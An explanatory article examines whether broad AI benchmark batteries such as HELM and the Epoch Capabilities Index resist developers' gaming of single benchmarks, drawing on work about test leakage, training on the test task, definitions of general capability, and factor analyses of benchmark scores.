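# Broad benchmark batteries as a defense against optimizing for single benchmarks

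## What a broad battery is and why it might resist gaming

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. A battery is a collection of benchmarks on different tasks. Its compilers report the results side by side or combine them into one score. Each benchmark in a battery is a component, and the number of different tasks is the battery's breadth. Batteries have become the usual way to judge large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the same model can translate, summarize, write code and answer legal questions, and no single test covers all of these tasks.

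Broad batteries may also discourage developers from optimizing for particular tests. Developers work hard to raise the scores by which customers and investors judge their models, so a high score on one benchmark may reflect preparation for that benchmark more than ability. Preparing for many different tests is harder, so if a battery is broad enough, the practical way to do well on it may be to build a more generally capable model.

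### How a score comes about

MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. To score a model, an evaluator turns each question into a prompt (the text that goes into the model), often with a few solved examples in front. A program compares the model's replies with the answer key, and the score is the share that match.

A benchmark score depends partly on how well a model handles the particular prompt format. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested OPT, a model from Meta, on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning with four options per question. OPT scored 79.1% when each option came in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, not far above guessing, when a single prompt listed all the options as an exam would, even though that prompt also contained five solved examples.

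Competition over scores is part of benchmarking. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces benchmarking to a short recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank models on the test set, and let their builders compete. According to the essay, technology executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders. When Google released Gemini 3, it included a table showing the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by the research group Epoch AI.

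Optimizing for a measure tends to make it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary indicators with a stable relationship to inflation mostly lost it once central banks adopted them as targets. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that AI is especially prone to this problem because training a model already consists of optimizing a number.

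### Three ways for a score to rise

When a developer's new model scores ten points higher than its last one, one possible cause is test leakage, the presence of the benchmark's own items in the training data. Leakage can be unintentional, because language models learn from huge amounts of web text and popular benchmarks are on the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open model of the same name, describes how the model's developers search the training text for approximate copies of test items and try to distinguish text derived from an item from text that merely shares a source with it. Approximate matching is necessary because even paraphrased or translated copies can inflate scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) notes this in its review of earlier work, and also mentions jumps of around 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for machine translation, with larger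 models gaining more.

A score can also rise when a developer trains the model on material that resembles the benchmark's task but does not contain its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" for this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating, and ask how much of the apparent progress it explains.

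Their experiment compared 56 base models, which have not yet been tuned into chat assistants, from before and after November 2023. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

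Leakage could produce a similar lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at HellaSwag and at ARC, a set of grade-school questions. In the standard format, where the option the model rates as the most likely continuation counts as its answer, newer models had no advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, a large advantage appeared. Memorized questions should have helped in the original format too, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation. Newer models may still be better at other things, but the result shows that gains from test preparation looked like progress on two of the most influential benchmarks of their time.

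The remaining cause is general improvement, which is the one everybody hopes for. The model has become better across the whole range of tasks that matter, including tasks nobody has tested, and its score rises too. People call this wide ability general capability, though the phrase has several exact meanings that may not agree. A ten-point rise looks the same on a leaderboard whatever its cause. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares the situation to choosing between a worse student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not.

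Targeting is work that aims to raise the score on a particular component, whether or not it makes the model better elsewhere. Training on the test task is the usual and accepted form. A broad battery is supposed to make targeting not worth the effort.

### HELM, the model of a broad battery

Early benchmarks gave each model one number, such as its accuracy at labeling the photographs in ImageNet. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two batteries of language tasks from the late 2010s, gave each model a list of scores and an average. In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which gives each model a table of scores.

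Each row of that table is a scenario, which combines a task with a kind of text and a language. One example is question answering over doctors' clinical notes in English. HELM has 16 core scenarios, and Liang and colleagues set out to measure seven things for each: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to disturbances such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Another 26 scenarios isolate single skills or risks, such as reasoning or the generation of disinformation, bringing the total to 42.

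HELM tested 30 models from 12 organizations under uniform conditions. Previously, published results covered an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios per model, and the original reports for two prominent models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96%. The tests required about $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

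HELM's builders first set out everything they would ideally test and then chose a feasible part of it, so they could say what was missing. The missing areas they list include every language other than English, and medical, financial, educational and customer-service texts. They also list commercial uses such as copywriting, users' experience of the model, planning, and misuse for spam and fraud.

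In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee present the project as a remedy for a lack of transparency, because companies were releasing models that nobody had compared on a common standard. HELM is a good example of deliberate coverage, but it was not designed to resist gaming or to test whether breadth does. The HELM paper mentions Goodhart's law in its discussion of limitations, as a reason to make sure that each dataset measures what it should. Liang and colleagues never argue there that having 42 scenarios protects any of them from gaming, and they concede that the extent of test leakage in the 30 models is largely unknown. They also left the question of a single overall score to future work, reasoning that no way of combining the results would suit everyone, although HELM's leaderboards have since used more than one aggregation rule (a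 rule that turns component scores into a single ranking).

HELM grew into a general software framework, and the project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists offshoots for medicine, images and audio. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026, the leaderboards stay online and volunteers maintain the code as time allows, but the maintainers no longer add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards.

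### The case for several metrics

The idea that several measures resist gaming better than one came to AI from management. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) described the harm of optimizing metrics without thought. Thomas and Uminsky later developed the post into a paper that added remedies, the first of which was to use "a slate of metrics" instead of one.

One of Thomas and Uminsky's cases shows why a second metric might help. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals canceled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Waiting times improved, but a second metric that counted canceled operations would have penalized this. For the claim about gaming, Thomas and Uminsky rely on a 2009 article by Likierman in *Harvard Business Review*, which recommends diverse metrics because "it's a lot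 harder to game several of them at once." Likierman's examples are the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, and the telecommunications company SoftBank, which measured performance over three time horizons.

This evidence is thin. The examples show that firms adopted several measures, but there are no figures on whether gaming then fell. Clifford Chance's criteria also included integrity and mentoring, which a person has to judge, whereas a program can score most benchmarks. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against reducing the slate of measures to a single score, but many AI leaderboards combine their components into one.

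*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) discusses the proposal and warns that choosing even one suitable metric is hard, and that several may give conflicting information which only an expert can interpret. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, explains why using several metrics might still work. Different metrics usually require different behavior, and these behaviors are to some extent in tension, so a trick that raises one score may not affect the next or may even lower it. Extra metrics also protect things that would otherwise go unmeasured. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, science and art make up none of it, and adding even a rough measure of them reduces the pressure to drop them. However, the evaluator must find and close the loopholes in every metric added.

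The most ambitious version of this hope for AI benchmarks is that the distortions of individual benchmarks might mostly cancel out across an enormous set of tasks. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes this possibility but doubts it.

### The argument and the main objection

None of these writers makes the full case that breadth protects a measure of general capability, but their partial arguments combine into a case with four premises.

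1. Coverage: the battery represents the tasks that matter.
2. Shared ability: one common ability drives most of the scores on the battery.
3. Transfer: gains made on the battery carry over to tasks outside it.
4. Cost: targeting each component separately costs more than improving the model in general.

Conclusion: optimizing for the whole battery comes close to optimizing for general capability.

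Each premise can fail while the others hold. Without coverage, a developer can neglect whatever the battery omits without lowering its model's scores. For example, a model could be useless in every language but English and score just as well on the first version of HELM. The premise of shared ability has some support, since Epoch AI finds that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so that a single dimension dominates the scores. But a developer might still raise all of those scores by methods that don't help with an unfamiliar task, and the transfer premise is needed to rule that out.

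Gaming a broad battery may take a developer more time than gaming a single benchmark. Suppose that preparing a model for one component takes a team a week. Preparing for HELM's 42 scenarios one by one would then take most of a year, while a general improvement counts toward all of them. This comparison assumes that preparing for one scenario doesn't help with the others, and it also depends on how much general improvement the team could make in the same time.

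The main objection is that a developer can target every component of a battery whose contents it knows. Benchmark builders usually publish their tests, and HELM's builders also released all their prompts. The developer doesn't need a separate project for each component. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, model families from Google and Meta, chose their mixtures of training data through extensive trials on benchmarks, and the same procedure can include forty benchmarks as well as two. Other developers put instructions and worked answers into the early stages of training, which prepares a model for a whole class of tests at once. Manheim similarly argues that testing students in more subjects is no protection if they cheat, because one method of cheating works on every test. If developers respond to a battery this way, a high score still reflects preparation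 for the tests, and adding components only leads developers to prepare for more of them.

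## What it would mean to optimize general capability

According to the argument for breadth, optimizing for a whole battery comes close to optimizing for general capability. Whether this is true depends on what "general capability" means, and researchers use the term for at least three things: average performance over a range of tasks, a common factor behind a model's scores, and efficiency in learning new skills.

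A thought experiment shows how these definitions differ. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 published tests and trains one model on separate practice material for each, until the model gets top marks on all of them. Suppose also that nothing this "drilled model" learns for one test helps it with any other task. It has a perfect record on a very broad battery, but whether it is generally capable depends on the definition.

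### Average performance over tasks

The simplest definition takes every task f, multiplies the model's score on it by a weight that reflects how much the task matters, and adds up the results:

general capability = Σ f(model) × weight(f)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, the total also lies between 0 and 1. The difficulty is choosing the weights. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Weighting every possible problem equally would therefore give every algorithm the same total, so one algorithm can be better than another only if some problems count for more.

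Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to choose the weights on principle. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions and hands out rewards, such as a game or an exam. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible, and Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight:

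Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Under their weights, agents that prefer simple explanations score higher.

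Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only records which actions have earned rewards would outscore it. The drilled model would probably do badly too. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar machine, a bundle of separate algorithms for the standard types of IQ question, which might get a respectable IQ score but be "next to useless" at anything else.

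However, simplicity is a less neutral basis for weights than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the few at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language (technically, the reference machine). Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The drilled model could therefore be rated almost perfectly intelligent. The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to say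 which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective." *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

A more practical approach is to weight tasks by what people want from a model. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that an evaluator's distribution of test cases can reflect how often each case arises or how important it is. Suppose the drilled model scores 1 on the tasks its tests cover and 0.2 on everything else, while a rival scores 0.8 everywhere. If the 1,000 tests cover 10% of the total weight, the drilled model averages 0.28, far below the rival. If they cover 75%, the two models tie. If they cover 95%, because they include nearly everything users ask for, the drilled model averages 0.96. By this definition it is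 then generally capable, even though its developer prepared it only for tests.

This calculation assumes that the drilled model learned the tasks and did not just memorize the test items. The title of Schaeffer's satirical 2023 paper, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, describes the extreme opposite case. A model that had only memorized the answers would score perfectly but could be useless even on the tasks the tests supposedly cover. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with randomness. If passing a fixed set of statistical tests made a sequence random, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They conclude that a set of tests can only estimate a concept and should never define it.

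### A common factor behind the scores

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lay behind the results. In its simplest form, the statistical model is:

score of model i on test j = loading of test j × factor value of model i + remainder

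A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the factor, and the rest of the score reflects test-specific skills and chance. By this definition, a model's general capability is its value on the factor. AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

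The drilled model would get a very high factor value, because it has top marks on every test used to estimate the factor. But Burden distinguishes performance on a test from the underlying capability that causes it, and here the cause is 1,000 separate skills. The factor value would predict an excellent score on a new, 1,001st test, but the drilled model would do badly. If the original tests covered nearly everything that users ask for, such failures would be rare and the factor value would usually predict well, though there would still be no general ability behind it.

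Drilling a single model on the tests would hardly change the overall pattern of scores, but if many developers drilled their models, that might itself create a common factor. If some developers prepared thoroughly for every test and others hardly prepared at all, the first group's models would score higher almost everywhere, and the analysis would produce a strong common factor that measured preparation. This is plausible, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead on both MMLU and GSM8K nearly disappeared once all models had the same practice.

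Even a factor that reflects real ability depends on the choice of tests. Chollet compares such a factor to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and basketball would probably correlate across people, and the common factor would be a reasonable measure of fitness. But this would not mean that a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

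Chollet's own definition concerns how a system acquires skill. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn the game, since nobody is born knowing it. This inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. In an extreme case, a program could store an enormous table of situations with a good response to each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game this way.

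OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Roughly, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

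Generalization difficulty is the share of a solution that the system still has to work out, given its training examples and what it knew at the start. Priors are the share of the solution that was built in, and experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do for complexity, and averages the result over the tasks in scope.

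The drilled model does poorly here because it needed a great deal of experience to reach perfect skill. If the practice material resembles the test closely enough, nothing remains to work out, so generalization difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing. This holds even if the 1,000 tests cover nearly everything that users ask for, because the model's skill still came from practice. Chollet applies the same reasoning to real batteries such as GLUE and SuperGLUE. Model developers know the tasks in advance and can train for them, so a battery with more known tasks would still only measure skill.

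This standard is demanding, and it may be the wrong one for many purposes. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people want only that task from the system. A hospital that needs summaries of clinical notes has little reason to care how much data the model needed to learn to write them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. The definition is also difficult to test. Chollet designed ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles, to be easy for people and hard to prepare for, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

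The case for breadth draws on all three definitions. Coverage matters most for average performance, shared ability refers to a common factor, and transfer concerns performance on unfamiliar tasks, which is close to Chollet's interest. Average performance over the tasks that matter, including untested ones, is probably the most useful standard for judging the conclusion, because it describes what users get and still penalizes a model that fails on requests it wasn't prepared for.

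### Whether a finite battery can stand for everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots and one for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" make the same mistake. Any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time, and adding more datasets does not solve this problem.

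They support this with the history of two prominent benchmarks. GLUE's builders informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The remaining tasks all involved judging an English sentence or pair of sentences. ImageNet's categories came from an existing English word database. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues would prefer to use benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

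One reply is that a battery only needs to sample the tasks that matter, much as an opinion poll can represent a country by interviewing a thousand people. This answers the objection that a battery is finite, but the history of GLUE and ImageNet raises a harder one. Polls work because they draw people at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that matter, and benchmark builders mostly choose what is convenient. HELM came closer to such a list by first setting out what it would ideally cover. But Burden points out that users can combine tasks freely, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem, and that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. The comparison with polling is also weakened by the fact that developers can train on published tests.

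### The problem of task weights

Even with a good selection of tasks, someone has to decide how much each one counts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human-level intelligence into ten areas, such as mathematics and working memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting "isn't neutral," because it amounts to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that cannot store new memories is missing something essential.

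Reynolds suggests illustrative alternative weights, based partly on research into human intelligence, that range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Applying them to GPT-5's ten published scores raises its total from 57% to about 64%. Part of the gain comes from giving only 7% to memory storage, where GPT-5 scores zero. That failure therefore lowers the total less than before, even though the objection emphasizes it.

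Equal weighting can also apply either to individual tasks or to groups of tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, gives each of six occupational areas the same weight. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so one human resources task counts about twice as much as one procurement task. Weighting all tasks equally would be just as easy to defend and could produce a different ranking.

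The method of averaging also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the ten-area scores with geometric means, which multiply scores together instead of adding them. A single zero would make the whole average zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on which coding agents try to make software run faster, uses a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculates that the ten lowest-scoring of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks carry 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight, depending on the submission.

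An average also treats a one-point gain on any task as the same amount of progress, even though accuracy matters more on some tasks than on others. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom might need 99%. Chollet's formula assigns each task its own value, but Chollet calls these values subjective, so the problem remains.

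A large collection of tasks tends to cancel out random distortions, but not those caused by a consistent bias in the choice of tasks. Suppose half of what users need is in English, but 90% of the tasks in a battery are. A model that scores 80 in English and 40 in other languages would average 76 on the battery, but 60 over what users need. Ten times as many tasks in the same proportions would still give 76. The battery's builders could correct the figure by changing the proportions or the weights, but to choose them they need to know what users need.

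## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test apparently unrelated things. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

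The shared-ability premise holds that scores on different benchmarks rise together because a common ability drives most of them. The pattern is well established, but its cause is much less certain.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation in a table of scores follows a single pattern. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst usually rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variance. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

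Suppose there are n benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, a positive number. Each benchmark then gets the same weight, 1/√n. The variance of a plain sum of the columns is n, from the benchmarks themselves, plus n(n − 1)r, from the correlations between them. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/n, gives 1 + (n − 1)r. The total variance in the table is n, so:

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

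If every pair among 39 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 20/39 of the variance, or about 51%, and each of the other 38 components accounts for 1.3%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 2.6%. As the number of benchmarks grows, the first component's share approaches the correlation between them, here 50%, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind barely reduces it.

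One component can therefore dominate even when benchmark scores are moderately correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, scores on one benchmark account for only a quarter of the variance in scores on another.

Unlike PCA, factor analysis, which goes back to Spearman, separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each. Some studies report how much of the shared variance a factor explains, and others report how much of the total variance a component explains, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

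### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used these correlations to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The index combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI analyzed its structure, and Epoch AI now lists 41. The method assumes that each model has one capability level and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Because some models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks, the index can compare an old model and a new one that have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

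Epoch AI found that one number per model predicts its benchmark scores well, which would not be the case if models had many unrelated abilities. It then ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the underlying data. The first component explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and no benchmark dominated. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of the total weight, with individual weights from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

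The next component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness," was much smaller. It had positive weights for benchmarks that test models as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights for the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

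Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to fill in the gaps. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using the best score if a model had several reasoning settings. It then transformed the scores to stretch the scale near 0 and 1, and filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. Epoch AI then used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those found in random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the Claudiness component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

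These choices may have affected the result. Filling in a model's missing scores from similar models can strengthen the main pattern and hide unusual strengths, because it assumes the models also perform similarly on the missing benchmarks. The eight-score minimum probably favors prominent general-purpose models over specialized ones. A component that fails parallel analysis may still be real but too small to detect with the available models.

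The dominant component also appears when no missing scores are filled in. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and kept only the 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. At that correlation, the formula above predicts that the first component explains 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79.4%.

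### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

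Scores on different benchmarks can rise together because the models share a common ability, or because developers improve separate skills at the same time. Suppose a company releases three models in turn, which score 40, 55 and 70 on each of three benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and law. Each model may have more of the common ability than the last. Alternatively, three teams may have gathered training data for the three subjects, with the company increasing every team's budget for each release. The scores correlate perfectly in both cases, and principal component analysis (PCA) assigns all of the variance to one component, so it can't distinguish greater common ability from increased spending.

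Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that targeted practice raised older models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so developers can raise scores in ways other than improving an ability common to all benchmarks. If improving that ability were the only way to raise any score, a broad battery would be almost unnecessary, because one benchmark would be enough apart from measurement error.

If each ability improved only when developers worked on it, optimizing for a battery would improve only the abilities it tests. Breadth would still encourage developers to work on more tasks, but users could not infer from a high score how well a model performs the tasks left out. The argument for breadth is most useful when targeted work can raise a single score but general improvement raises all of them.

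AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, though such data could also improve performance on other tasks.

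Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark whose items are not in the training data and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If they do, the deep explanation becomes more plausible. But outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could distort the sample. The comparison should also use models of similar age, since a newer model is likely to beat a much older one at almost anything.

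A more direct test is to improve a model in one area and see whether its scores in other areas change. Those scores should all rise in the deep world and stay the same in the contingent world. Such experiments also provide evidence about the transfer premise.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the cause of the correlations as unknown, but it cites some evidence against the strictest contingent view. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large software packages from scratch, they also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some skills carry over, but it is unclear how far they carry over to less similar tasks.

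Psychologists have had a similar debate about human intelligence for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes between the general factor as a statistical summary and as a cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise from overlap between tests. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Two tests then share 49 skills on average, and their scores correlate at about 0.7, even though none of the skills is general. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities that start out separate help one another grow.

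Thomson's account may be a better guide to AI than either extreme. If it is right, a broad battery uses most of the pool of skills, so raising scores across the battery should help with untested tasks that draw on the same pool, but not with tasks that need skills outside it.

### Studies that find one factor or several

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gave an influential early version of the one-dimensional picture. They ran a PCA on the scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the top three about 97%. They interpreted the three as general, reasoning and programming ability. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also used the components to predict GPT-4's performance on agent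 tasks from the results of weaker models, so the shared dimensions helped predict performance on tasks outside the original table, at least among the models of that time.

Part of the dominant dimension may reflect how large or recent a model is. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Model size and release date could play the same role as age.

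*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. A standard factor analysis produced one factor with 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and scores follow S-shaped curves. This produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, which roughly corresponded to simple counting and parsing, tasks that need some feel for meaning, and multi-step reasoning.

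Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size. But a version with S-shaped curves and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Rescaling the scores, more than adjusting for size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Rescaling doesn't always have this effect, though. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the dominant factor stronger.

On the newer leaderboard, where most companies don't publish model sizes, Zhu looked at release dates instead. The date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change runs from a small increase to a drop of 33 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from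 90% to 77%. A common dimension therefore remains even among models of similar age. The lower figures may understate it, because newer models are often better and removing the date trend also removes that real progress.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The earlier group had only eight models and the later one four, too few for a firm conclusion.

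Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that the remaining scores mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. When the weights are nearly equal, removing the component forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a higher score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative, because it suggests that they share something beyond the general dimension.

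The number of factors a study finds also depends on the rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They kept factors that each explained more variance than an average task, and required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. These rules usually keep more factors than parallel analysis, with which Zhu found only one. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

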